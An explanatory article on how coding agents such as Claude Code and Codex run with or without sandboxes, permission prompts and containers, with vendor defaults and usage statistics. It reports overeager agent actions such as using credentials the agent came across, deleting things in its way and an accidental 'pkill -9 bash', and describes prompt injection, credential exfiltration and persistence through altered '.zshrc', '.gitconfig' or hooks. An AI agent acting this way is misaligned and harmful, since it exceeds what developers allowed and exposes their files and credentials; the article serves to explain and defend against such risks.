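# Why developers run coding agents on the bare host without isolation

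## What it means to run a coding agent on the bare host

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands, in a loop, to finish a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A developer can install one on the laptop that holds the rest of their work and start it in a project's folder. The agent runs on the bare host if it uses the developer's own machine and user account, and neither the vendor nor the developer has added limits on what its commands can access. Those commands can then access anything the developer's account can. Many developers also turn off the agent's requests for approval before it acts, although vendors advise them to isolate the agent first.

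### The agent loop

The language model cannot run anything. It takes in text and produces text, usually on the vendor's servers. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything except the model, including the loop, the tools and the safety controls, and it is the program the developer installs. It can be very small. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent in the study, has roughly 100 lines of code and a single tool, the command shell.

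*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through OpenAI's agent. A developer asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file. The harness sends that request to the model with a list of available tools, a note on the current folder and a description of the permissions in force. The model replies with a structured request to call the shell tool with `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command on the developer's machine, adds the printed text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model may then request another command or end the turn with an ordinary message to the developer.

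One turn can contain hundreds of these calls. For a request to fix failing tests, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The model wrote much of the code that runs in such a sequence only moments earlier, so nobody could have vetted it in advance. Whatever a command prints, including the contents of a web page or a stranger's repository, becomes part of the model's next input.

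A programming tool can use a language model without giving it a shell. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Rombaut's taxonomy of thirteen open-source agents, covers one such research system, Agentless. Its model produces only text, which the surrounding program parses, and the tests run in a Docker container. The agents that developers use interactively let the model run commands, which raises the question of what those commands can reach.

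### What the developer's account can reach

An operating system attaches a user's identity to every process the user starts, and any process that those processes start inherits it too. When a process tries to open a file, the system compares that identity with the file's permissions. The result is the same whether the agent or the developer issued the command. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

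On a typical laptop, an agent running on the bare host can reach far more than the project. It can read other repositories in neighbouring folders, the keys in `~/.ssh` that log the developer in to servers and code-hosting sites, Amazon cloud logins in `~/.aws/credentials`, and the access tokens that many projects keep in a file called `.env`. It can also use command-line tools that the developer has already logged in, such as those for a cloud provider or a code host, without ever handling a password. It can connect to the internet, to databases running on the laptop, and to an employer's internal services if the laptop is connected to them.

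A command can do damage by changing certain files. NVIDIA's AI Red Team gives several examples in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The shell runs `~/.zshrc` automatically, so a line added there runs later, outside the agent. An altered `~/.gitconfig` can redirect data to an attacker's address, and a tampered copy of `python` in `~/.local/bin` can run in place of the real one.

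Strict file permissions give little protection against a coding agent on the bare host, because its commands run under the developer's own account. Anthropic documents that on Linux, Claude Code stores its keys in a file that only the owner can read. This keeps out other accounts on the machine, but not the agent's commands. Without administrator rights, those commands still can't rewrite protected system folders, but most of what a developer would mind losing belongs to the account. Uncommitted work, for example, is harder to recreate than an operating system is to reinstall.

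### Who approves an action, and what confines it

Coding agents offer two kinds of control that people often confuse. Approval determines whether an action runs, while confinement limits what it can reach once it is running. OpenAI's *Sandbox* calls them "different controls that work together", and Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* makes the same distinction for Claude Code.

The familiar form of approval is the permission prompt, in which the agent asks the user before it runs a command or edits a file. The developer can also write rules in advance that allow particular commands, or use an automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. A skip-permission mode, informally called "YOLO mode", removes the prompts, so actions run without approval. Part of the confusion comes from tools in which a single option changes both approval and sandboxing. For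 example, Codex's "full access" setting turns off both the prompts and the sandbox.

Approval has a structural weakness because the harness judges a command before it starts, mostly from its text. Once the command launches a process of its own, as NVIDIA points out, the harness can neither monitor nor control what that process does. A developer who approves `npm test` approves whatever the project's test script contains, including a line the agent has just added. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent's file tools prompt before they leave the project folder, but an approved shell command can still write anywhere the account can. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, list as a common misunderstanding the belief that a rule against `rm -rf`, the usual command for deleting a folder, means the agent can never delete files. A two-line Python script can delete them without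 matching the rule. After many harmless prompts, people also tend to accept the next one unread, a habit known as approval fatigue.

The operating system enforces confinement on the running process, so the limits hold however the command is written, but they don't prevent harmful actions inside the boundary. For example, a sandbox that lets the agent write to the project folder also lets it delete everything in that folder.

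Since a developer can set the two controls independently, four combinations are possible.

| Permission prompts | Isolation | Everyday example | Bare host? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| On | On | A developer opens an unfamiliar repository in a container and still reads each command before approving it | No |
| Off | On | A developer leaves an agent to upgrade a project's libraries overnight in a virtual machine that holds only a copy of the repository | No |
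| On | Off | A developer works in the laptop's ordinary terminal and approves `npm install`, then `git commit`, as the prompts appear | Yes |
| Off | Off | In the same terminal, a developer turns the prompts off and goes to lunch while the agent repairs the tests | Yes |

Only the isolation column determines whether an agent is on the bare host. A developer who reads every prompt may still be running the agent there, whereas an agent in a virtual machine is isolated even if it works while the developer sleeps. Counting people who have switched off prompts therefore doesn't measure how many work without isolation, or vice versa. The bottom row worries security teams most because neither a person nor a boundary stands between the model's output and the developer's files. Using an automated reviewer counts as having prompts off because the developer no longer sees each action, although some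 check remains. Anthropic describes its own reviewer as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary.

Real set-ups do not always fit into one row. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file tools follow permission rules instead, and several helper processes run with the user's full access, including hooks (scripts that run at set moments in a session) and local MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to other tools and services). Codex has a similar gap, according to Bolin, because its sandbox covers the shell tool but tools from MCP servers have to supply their own protection. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing, the program by default shows a warning and runs the commands unconfined, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. A developer who misses the warning is then on the bare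 host without knowing it. Pi, a deliberately minimal open-source agent, ships with no sandbox because its makers think a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", a phrase Barbaste and colleagues quote from Pi's documentation.

### Forms of isolation

The lightest form is the in-place sandbox, which uses operating-system rules to limit the files and network addresses a command can reach while it runs in the developer's existing environment. The agent can still use the compilers and package managers already on the laptop. macOS has a built-in mechanism for this called Seatbelt, and the usual tool on Linux is bubblewrap. Codex on Linux, for example, uses bubblewrap to make the whole file system read-only to the command except for the project folder, and to block its network access. Processes that the command starts inherit the same limits, so the test script that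 got past the prompt is still restricted.

A sandbox can restrict less than its name suggests. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only in the working folder but read almost everywhere, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. It also relies on a proxy that prompts the developer the first time a command tries to reach a new internet domain. Anthropic argues that both file and network limits are necessary, because a hijacked agent could send out the SSH keys if the network were open, or tamper with the machine to regain network access if the file system were open.

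A container is a group of processes that has its own view of the file system and network but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs inside it see a file system built from a prepared image, plus any folders the developer mounts. Keys in the developer's home folder and tools installed on the host are therefore missing unless they are mounted or included in the image. A dev container is defined by a file in the project and serves as the developer's working environment, typically through a code editor. Five of the agents in *Inside the Scaffold*, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, run every command in a Docker container and rely on it as their main safety mechanism. The shared kernel is the weak point because a flaw in it may let a process escape the container.

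A microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel that is built to start quickly, blocks that route. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each agent in its own microVM. Processes inside cannot see the host's processes or any files beyond those the developer shares, and an attacker would have to break the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to get out. Docker's version also contains its own Docker engine, so an agent can build and start containers without touching the engine on the laptop. A conventional virtual machine offers the same kind of separation with more overhead.

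The setup furthest from the bare host is a remote machine, often a virtual machine in the cloud, where the agent works on a copy of the project. The laptop's files and logins are not on that machine. In the cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts, even the GitHub credential stays outside the machine, which holds only a short-lived substitute that works for one session. A proxy attaches the real credential to requests on their way to GitHub.

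This order ranks setups by separation, which does not guarantee safety. In its guidance on deploying agents, Anthropic rates container isolation as "setup dependent" and virtual machine isolation as excellent "with correct setup". A container with the whole home folder mounted and an open network exposes more than a tightly restricted in-place sandbox does. Some exposure remains in every setup. An agent with any outbound connection can leak what it can read, and an agent with write access to the project can damage its code. The prompts and files that the model works on still go to the model's provider.

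### Causes of harm

Anthropic sorts the dangerous things an agent might do by cause. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by treating a shared resource as a test resource. In an overeager action, it pursues the developer's goal by steps the developer never authorised. A summary of Anthropic's post by gu-log (2026) gives the examples of using a credential the agent came across and deleting something that seemed to be in the way. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in content the agent reads make it act for someone other than the user. The fourth cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic had not seen this in practice as of March 2026.

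Working only on trusted code reduces the risk of injection, which according to NVIDIA arrives through things like malicious repositories, pull requests and the instruction files that agents read at start-up. It does not prevent the agent's own mistakes and overeager actions, which need no attacker. Approval prompts help against any of these causes only if the developer spots the bad command among the harmless ones, whereas isolation does not depend on anyone spotting it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials which never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is the user, the model or an attacker. On the bare host, the credentials are already within the agent's reach when the session starts.

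## What vendors ship by default and what their documentation advises

Codex runs shell commands in an in-place sandbox by default and asks before a command goes beyond it. Claude Code starts with its sandbox off and, since late September 2026, has sent actions that used to need the developer's approval to an automated reviewer. A developer who installs Claude Code on a laptop and keeps the defaults therefore works on the bare host with most permission prompts off. This is consistent with the advice of Anthropic, which requires isolation only for the mode that also removes the reviewer and recommends it as an extra layer of defence for unattended sessions that keep the reviewer.

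The two vendors' settings, according to Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, compare as follows.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Permission prompts by default | Mostly off in interactive sessions, where an automated reviewer decides | On for edits outside the project folder and for network access, off for routine work inside it |
| Sandbox by default | Off until the developer enables it | On: commands can write only to the project and temporary folders and have no network access |
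| Unrestricted setting | `bypassPermissions`, or the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | `danger-full-access` with approvals set to `never`, or the flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` (alias `--yolo`) |
| What it removes | The automated reviewer and nearly all prompts | The sandbox and the prompts |
| Advice attached | Use only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines | "Not recommended"; where the sandbox cannot run, let a container provide the isolation |

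Claude Code adopted its current default in 2026. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, which uses the automated reviewer, terminal users had to turn it on with `claude --enable-auto-mode`, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It later became the starting mode on the individual and team subscriptions, and from version 2.1.283 it is the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Morph's company blog post *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026) lists the change under version 2.1.284, dated 28 September.

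Some sessions still start with prompts on. Sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health data begin in the older, prompting mode, and developers who had already saved a different starting mode keep it. Scripted runs, started with `claude -p`, also begin in the prompting mode, but nobody is there to answer, so Claude Code denies any call that needs approval.

### Claude Code's permission modes

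Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. In Manual mode, Claude reads files without asking and stops before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command or use the network. Its value in configuration files is still `default`, although that name is no longer accurate. Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code and does not list isolation as a requirement for it. When auto mode is available, the prompt for a shell command includes an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode.

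The next mode, `acceptEdits`, lets Claude create and edit files in the working folder without asking. Claude can also run a few file commands there without approval, including `rm`, which deletes files. Anthropic suggests this mode for developers who would rather review changes afterwards in their editor or with `git diff`. However, `git diff` does not show the loss of a file that the developer never added to version control.

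In `plan` mode, Claude explores the code and writes a proposal, and Claude Code normally blocks edits until the developer approves the proposal. On the approval screen, the developer can choose to continue in auto mode or to approve each edit by hand. If the developer started an interactive terminal session with `bypassPermissions` available, Claude Code still instructs Claude to plan without editing, but it doesn't block any edits Claude attempts.

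Under `auto`, reads and edits in the working folder mostly run immediately, and a second model reviews most other actions. By default, this reviewer blocks launching another agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or `--no-sandbox`, which turn off permission prompts and sandboxing respectively. Anthropic's advice on leaving auto mode unattended is less clear. The company does not require an isolation boundary for it, but describes the built-in shell sandbox alone as insufficient for fully unattended runs.

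In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code also runs without prompts, but it refuses every action that would have needed one unless the developer has approved it in advance. Anthropic intends the mode for automated pipelines, where nobody is present to answer. An agent in this mode can do less than one in Manual mode, so running without prompts does not necessarily give an agent more freedom.

The last mode, `bypassPermissions`, runs nearly everything immediately. That includes writes to what Anthropic calls protected paths, the files and folders that Claude Code guards in the other modes by prompting the user, refusing the write or asking the reviewer. Among them are `.zshrc` and `.gitconfig`, two of the files that NVIDIA's red team said an agent could use to do damage that outlasts the session.

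### What `bypassPermissions` still checks

Claude Code still blocks any command that matches a deny rule and prompts for any that matches an ask rule. It also still prompts for tools that need a person's answer and for outside services that the developer's organisation has set to require approval. For a developer who has written no rules, the main remaining safeguard is a check on deletions.

Before running an `rm` or `rmdir` command, Claude Code checks whether it targets the root of the file system, a folder directly beneath the root, the developer's home folder, the working folder or any of the working folder's parents. It also flags `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, because it would delete from the root if the variable were empty. In the terminal, if nobody answers the resulting prompt within two minutes, Claude Code blocks the deletion and suggests another approach for Claude to try, so work can continue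 while the developer is away. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately. Since version 2.1.311, developers can turn off this check too, with the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

The check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, and Anthropic's definition treats `rm -rf ~/Documents` as an ordinary command unless the project lies inside that folder. Like a rule against `rm -rf`, the check does not catch a Python script that deletes the same files. Anthropic says the check can also miss some commands and does not replace an operating-system control. By default, nothing in this mode checks whether a command reads the developer's credentials or sends them elsewhere. Anthropic describes the mode as offering "no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions".

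Even with the shell sandbox enabled, Claude can by default rerun a sandboxed command outside it, and `bypassPermissions` can approve that retry without a prompt. The developer has to turn on a separate strict setting to stop these retries.

### One warning, and who can switch the mode on

The first time a developer starts an interactive session with `bypassPermissions` enabled, Claude Code shows a dialog asking them to accept responsibility for what it does without permission checks. If they decline, the program exits. If they accept, it records the answer in their user settings file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, and later sessions skip the dialog unless that entry is deleted. A label in the status bar still shows when the mode is active. Runs with `claude -p` never show the dialog.

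The same user settings file can make `bypassPermissions` the starting mode for every session. After accepting the mode once and adding one line of configuration, a developer can use it in any project without typing `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

Claude Code ignores `bypassPermissions` in a project's `.claude/settings.json` and starts the session in Manual mode, so a repository cannot choose that mode for the people who clone it. Anthropic explains this rule only for its cloud sessions, where the aim is to stop a repository's checked-in settings from starting a session in this mode. The same reasoning fits a laptop, since a hostile repository could otherwise switch off the prompts of anyone who opened it. Claude Code also ignores `auto` in a project file but accepts the other modes. In terminal sessions, a project can therefore select `acceptEdits`, which lets edits and deletions in its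 own folder run without prompts.

### Codex's defaults and full access

Codex has three sandbox modes, `read-only`, `workspace-write` and `danger-full-access`, and its main approval policies are `on-request` and `never`. For a folder under version control, OpenAI recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`. Codex then edits files and runs routine commands in the project without asking, but prompts before it writes elsewhere or uses the network. For a folder without version control, OpenAI recommends `read-only`, presumably because the developer would have no earlier version to restore.

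In daily use, Codex also runs many commands without asking the user. Unlike with Claude Code's default, the operating system limits those commands, whether or not a reviewer would have judged them safe. Pi, at the other end of the range, ships with no sandbox.

Full access (`danger-full-access` with `never`) removes the sandbox and the prompts, and it has two less obvious effects. It ends the default sandbox's read-only protection of the project's `.git` folder and of `.codex`, where Codex keeps its settings. It also switches Codex's web search from an index that OpenAI maintains to live pages. OpenAI uses the index to reduce exposure to prompt injection, so full access exposes the agent to more untrusted text while removing its sandbox.

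A developer who only wants fewer interruptions does not need to remove the sandbox. The `never` policy works with every sandbox mode, and with `workspace-write` Codex does what it can inside the sandbox without asking. A separate setting opens the network while keeping the limits on where commands can write. For developers who want network access and no prompts, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* page points to `danger-full-access`, although the narrower combination of settings appears elsewhere on the same page. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026), which introduced OpenAI's automated reviewer, describes the earlier choice as one between a default with frequent approvals and full access, leaving out the sandboxed `never` setting. A developer tired of prompts could understandably conclude that removing the sandbox was the only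 way to stop them.

The name of OpenAI's `--full-auto` flag sounded unrestricted, but OpenAI described it as the lower-risk preset, with the sandbox on and approvals on request. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that OpenAI has since removed the flag. It also reports that version 0.149.0 removed `untrusted`, a stricter approval policy that let only known-safe commands run unprompted.

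The ChatGPT desktop app, which also runs Codex, leaves full access out of the permissions menu until the user enables it in settings. Enabling it does not select it or change existing chats. OpenAI's advice on when to use full access is looser than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Permissions* reserves the unrestricted profile for cases where "that broad access is intentional", a condition that a developer meets by deliberately choosing full access on a personal laptop. Anthropic's warning depends on where the agent is running, which is harder to satisfy by intention alone.

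### The container advice and its limit

Anthropic warns that `bypassPermissions` should be used only in "isolated environments like containers, VMs, or dev containers without internet access". Claude Code usually can't work with no internet access at all, because it has to reach a model on remote servers. A practical alternative is a firewall that allows outbound connections only to a short list of addresses, and Anthropic publishes an example dev container with one.

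Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not satisfy Anthropic's advice, because it covers only shell commands. Anthropic accepts a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime. The runtime, a beta research preview, is a package that applies the same kind of operating-system rules to the entire Claude Code process without a container. By default it blocks the network and nearly all writes, so the developer must allow the project folder, Claude Code's own configuration paths and the addresses it needs before a session can do useful work. These permissions can weaken the boundary, because a session that can write to places from which Claude Code loads its configuration can leave behind a hook that runs unsandboxed at the next launch.

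Anthropic warns in its dev container documentation that when Claude Code runs in a dev container with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, a malicious project can still exfiltrate anything inside the container, including the Claude Code credentials in `~/.claude`. It advises developers to use dev containers only with repositories they trust, to monitor what Claude does, and to keep secrets such as `~/.ssh` out of the container. It also recommends tokens that expire quickly or work for a single repository. The project folder is exposed too, because it is normally a folder on the host that the container can write to. If Claude changes a build script there, the script changes on the host immediately, and the developer may later run it outside the container.

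The simplest installation route in Anthropic's documentation adds Claude Code to an existing dev container with a few lines of configuration, but it omits the firewall included in the example configuration. Rebuilding a container normally discards its home folder, so Anthropic also describes how to keep the login in a storage volume that survives, which leaves credentials within reach for longer. The example configuration gives each project its own volume. If all projects shared one, a malicious repository could read the login and every project's session history.

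OpenAI gives nearly the same warning about its own dev container. With Codex's sandbox off, a malicious project can exfiltrate anything in the container, including the Codex credentials, and OpenAI also recommends this setup only for trusted repositories. The example container includes bubblewrap, so Codex can keep its own sandbox running inside it if the container has the necessary privileges. OpenAI goes further in Codex's cloud service, where project secrets are available only while a setup phase installs dependencies and are removed before the agent starts. The agent then works offline unless the user enables internet access.

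Both companies treat isolation mainly as a way to protect the rest of the machine, and neither presents a container as a safe place to run an unrestricted agent on code from strangers.

### Whether the vendors' own examples follow the advice

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler over nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, at a cost of almost $20,000 in API charges. A short shell script ran every session with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and started a new one whenever an agent's last session ended. Each agent worked in its own Docker container on its own copy of the code and sent finished work to a shared repository. The agents had no internet access while they wrote the compiler, so the experiment met the strict reading of Anthropic's warning as well as the advice to use a container.

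The advice is meant for accidents such as the time Claude ran `pkill -9 bash`, which kills every running bash shell it can reach. The command ended Claude's own session and the loop. On a developer's laptop, it would close every bash session under that account, along with whatever was running in them.

In the post, Carlini tells readers to run the loop "in a container, not your actual machine", but the printed script has no container command. A developer who pasted it into an ordinary terminal would start an unrestricted agent on the bare host, and would not see the warning dialog because the script uses `claude -p`.

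The example configuration in OpenAI's account of running Codex safely allows only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes, so a developer working under it cannot select full access. It sends approval requests to the automated reviewer and makes everything under `~/development` writable. Making the whole folder writable is convenient but gives up some protection, since an agent working on one project can alter every other project there.

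On Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses to start in `bypassPermissions` mode as the root user unless it is in a sandbox it recognises. It does not check whether it is in a container, so it can start in this mode from an ordinary laptop account but may refuse to in a container that runs as root. Anthropic calls a dev container that a team adds to its repositories "a convention rather than an enforcement boundary", and suggests that companies use device management if they need to prevent work outside it. Administrators can also disable `bypassPermissions` mode. Without such controls, developers decide for themselves whether to follow the advice on isolation, and the documentation does not record how many do.

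## How often agents run unprompted or unisolated: settings files and usage records

As of August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic does not report how many of those sessions ran in a container or virtual machine, as its documentation advises, rather than on the bare host. A vendor can log the permission mode because it is a setting of the agent, but the developer sets up the container or virtual machine separately, and the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published on modes do not cover it. Evidence on isolation comes mainly from surveys, and the one that covers it most directly had 68 respondents who use coding agents.

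### Permission rules saved in public repositories

When a Claude Code user keeps approving similar commands, the program offers to save a rule so that it can stop asking. It stores the rule in the project's folder, in `.claude/settings.local.json`, which the user can also edit by hand. The rule `Bash(rm:*)`, for example, lets the agent run the delete command `rm` with any arguments in that project. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 of these files from public GitHub repositories and counted what they allow.

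UpGuard does not explain how it searched GitHub or when it downloaded the files. It treated each line of a file as one permission and calculated the share of files that contained it. The permissions it called risky are mostly wildcard rules, which cover a command with any arguments.

| Command allowed | What the agent can do without a prompt | Share of files |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `git add` | Mark changes for the next commit | 32.6% |
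| `find` | Search for files, and run other commands through the `-exec` option | 29.0% |
| `git commit` | Record changes in the project's history | 24.5% |
| `rm` | Delete files and folders | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Download from or upload to any address | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Send commits to a remote repository | 19.7% |
| `python` or `python3` | Run any Python script | 14.5% |
| `node` | Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
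| `sed` | Edit text, including writing to files | 8.2% |
| `awk` | Process text, and run system commands | 5.1% |
| `bash` | Start a new shell and run anything in it | 2.6% |

Another 11.4% of files allowed web fetches from any site or from a domain as broad as github.com. Only 1.1% contained a deny rule.

The best-known result comes from UpGuard's press release *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026). The closest match in the data is the `rm` rule, which appears in 4,101 files (22.2%). CIO Influence's reprint of the full release lists that finding first, followed by the nearly 20% of files that let the agent push code. UpGuard describes those pushes as going to the project's main repository without human review, but the rule only removes the prompt on the developer's machine, and a repository can still require a review before it accepts the change.

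Permission to delete files falls far short of "unrestricted workstation access". Rules for `python`, `node` and `bash` come closer, because a developer who allows any script has in effect allowed any command. UpGuard reports the share of files with each of these rules but not the share with at least one, which could be anywhere from 14.5% to 31.5% depending on how much they overlap. If `find` is included, as UpGuard argues it should be, the minimum rises to 29%. Although the headline figure is based on the wrong rule, it may therefore be too low as a measure of how many files give the agent access to the whole account.

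### From files to developers

UpGuard calls the 4,101 files "users", but Claude Code keeps one local settings file per project, so someone with ten public projects can contribute ten files. UpGuard does not report how many people the files came from. It found 8,341 instances of permissions containing a username, in paths such as `/Users/johndoe/`, and could have used these to roughly estimate the number of people.

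The sample is also unusual because it includes only developers who committed their local settings files to a repository. UpGuard notes that developers would usually list such files in `.gitignore`, which tells Git what to leave out. Those who didn't may be less experienced or less careful than other users, though UpGuard assumes they saw nothing sensitive in the file. The data is also weak evidence about company developers, whose repositories are mostly private.

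These files also overrepresent people who save rules. A developer who reads and approves each command individually may never create one, and so would be missing from UpGuard's denominator. On the other hand, each file covers only one project. A developer with a cautious file in one folder may have allowed `rm` in another, or in the user-wide settings that never reach GitHub. These errors bias the figure in opposite directions, and the data doesn't show which is larger. The one-in-five figure therefore describes only the settings files that people left in public repositories.

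### From allow rules to prompts switched off

An allow rule is much narrower than skip-permission mode, although the press release's subtitle, which warns of "YOLO Mode" risks, suggests that UpGuard counted developers using that mode. With `Bash(rm:*)` saved, the agent deletes files without asking but still prompts before it installs a package or connects to a server. A session with that rule could contain dozens of prompts.

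The files UpGuard collected are also poor evidence of how many developers use skip-permission mode, because a project's settings cannot turn it on. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms that this includes the local settings file. A command-line flag or the user-wide settings can turn it on, but neither appears in a project's repository. Someone who always uses the flag sees hardly any prompts and has little reason to save rules, so the heaviest users of the mode could have the fewest saved rules in the sample.

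Interpreter rules are the hardest to classify. A developer who has allowed `python` still sees prompts for other commands and may feel that the agent is supervised, but a hijacked agent could do the same things from a Python script without triggering a prompt.

The effect of a saved rule also depends on the mode. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as `Bash(python:*)`, so that those commands go to the automated reviewer. The rules apply again when the user returns to another mode. UpGuard's data is from before auto mode became the default, so the same settings files would give an agent less freedom today in a session that starts in auto mode.

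UpGuard's count doesn't measure isolation. A developer who lets the agent do anything inside a dev container can have the same `settings.local.json` as one who works on the bare host. In the container, broad permission to delete files is close to what Anthropic recommends.

### Security rules that developers write in prose

Few of UpGuard's files contained deny rules, but developers also write prohibitions, such as "never run npm publish", in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of plain-language instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The model may not obey them. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined how many such rules Claude Code could enforce if developers put them in its settings instead.

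Yan took 481 `CLAUDE.md` files from public GitHub repositories and extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and judged whether Claude Code documents a control, such as a permission rule or a sandbox setting, that covers the whole rule without extra code. Two security practitioners labelled 180 of the extracts without seeing the model's answers or each other's, and Yan used their labels to estimate the rate for all the extracts. On the strictest reading, 4.4% of the security rules had a matching control (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). On a looser reading, about 16% did.

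Some prohibitions are easy to convert into deny rules. "Do not run rails credentials" can become one because Claude Code can recognise the command. To enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", a developer would need a separate scanner, because the built-in controls match commands and file paths but cannot inspect a commit for secrets. Both rules are ordinary sentences in the same file, and the developer gets no feedback on which one Claude Code could enforce.

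The study has limits similar to UpGuard's. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance, so the 481 files are not a random sample. A practitioner's full reading of 50 files showed that the keyword search had captured 66.3% of their security rules, and the rules it missed may differ from those it found. Yan also checked whether a control exists, not whether the developer had switched it on, so the share of these rules that a control was actually enforcing could be well below 4.4%.

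This is a partial defence of the developers in UpGuard's sample, since some of them may have wanted restrictions that a deny rule can't express. It doesn't apply to `rm` or `curl`, because a one-line rule would block those commands or require a prompt before they run.

Many projects have no written security rules. Yan cites an earlier study of 2,303 agent instruction files, of which 14.8% contained security-related content, and another of 12,110 rules files for the Cursor editor, in which about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. (This figure is unrelated to Yan's own 4.4%.) Like allow rules, instruction files don't show whether the developer kept prompts on or used a container, so a developer whose repository is full of warnings to the agent could still be running it unrestricted on a laptop.

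### What a 93% or 97% acceptance rate means

Usage logs don't depend on who chooses to publish their settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting 97%, which means the share rejected had fallen from 7% to 3%. Anthropic does not explain the change. Users may have become less attentive, or the models may have proposed fewer bad commands. Users who disliked prompts may also have switched to other modes, which would change whose decisions the figure covers.

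The 3% rejection rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than people often assume. Most prompts concern routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a perfectly attentive user would accept nearly all of them. If one proposed command in a hundred deserved refusal, the ideal acceptance rate would be 99%. Anthropic contrasts the 3% rate with the 39% rate at which users reject plans that Claude presents for approval. But plans invite disagreement about design, so users could give both equal attention and still reject plans far more often.

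Anthropic has better evidence from a test in which it knew the right answer. A research company had 1,053 paid testers complete a coding task, during which one permission prompt was replaced with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as approval fatigue predicts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers on their own machines may do better. Even so, the result makes it hard to read the 97% as mostly careful approval.

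The acceptance rate also leaves out every command that never produced a prompt. In a session with `bypassPermissions` on, the agent might run 200 commands, none of which would count toward the rate. An acceptance rate of 97% therefore does not mean that 97% of commands run unread or that 97% of users have turned prompts off.

### Allow rules across Claude Code's users

Anthropic's logs also provide a rough check on UpGuard's findings. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as `python` or `node`. It treats these interpreter rules as practically equivalent to allowing any shell command.

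It is not clear whether those last two percentages are shares of all active users or only of users who created rules. In the first case, 48% of users have a rule that permits almost anything, and nearly everyone who created a shell rule created a very broad one. In the second, about 24% of all users have such a rule. The second reading is closer to UpGuard's figures, in which 14.5% of files allowed Python and 14.4% allowed Node.js. But UpGuard counted files and Anthropic counted users, so a user with several projects needs only one broad rule to appear in Anthropic's total.

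Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used `bypassPermissions` or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The figure includes both people who once stopped the prompts for `npm test` and people who work in skip-permission mode every day, so it is useful mainly as an upper bound on the share of those users who have ever used `bypassPermissions`.

### Sessions that start or run without approval

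Shares of sessions are more useful than shares of users for estimating how often agents run unprompted. The 25% figure for sessions that start in `bypassPermissions` covers only interactive sessions, so it excludes scripted runs such as the loop in Carlini's compiler experiment. It also reflects only the starting mode, which a user may change during the session.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of agent autonomy based on records of Claude Code use. New users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also reports full auto-approval in 20% of new users' sessions. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*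 (2026), which reproduces text from the study, adds that the data covers all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

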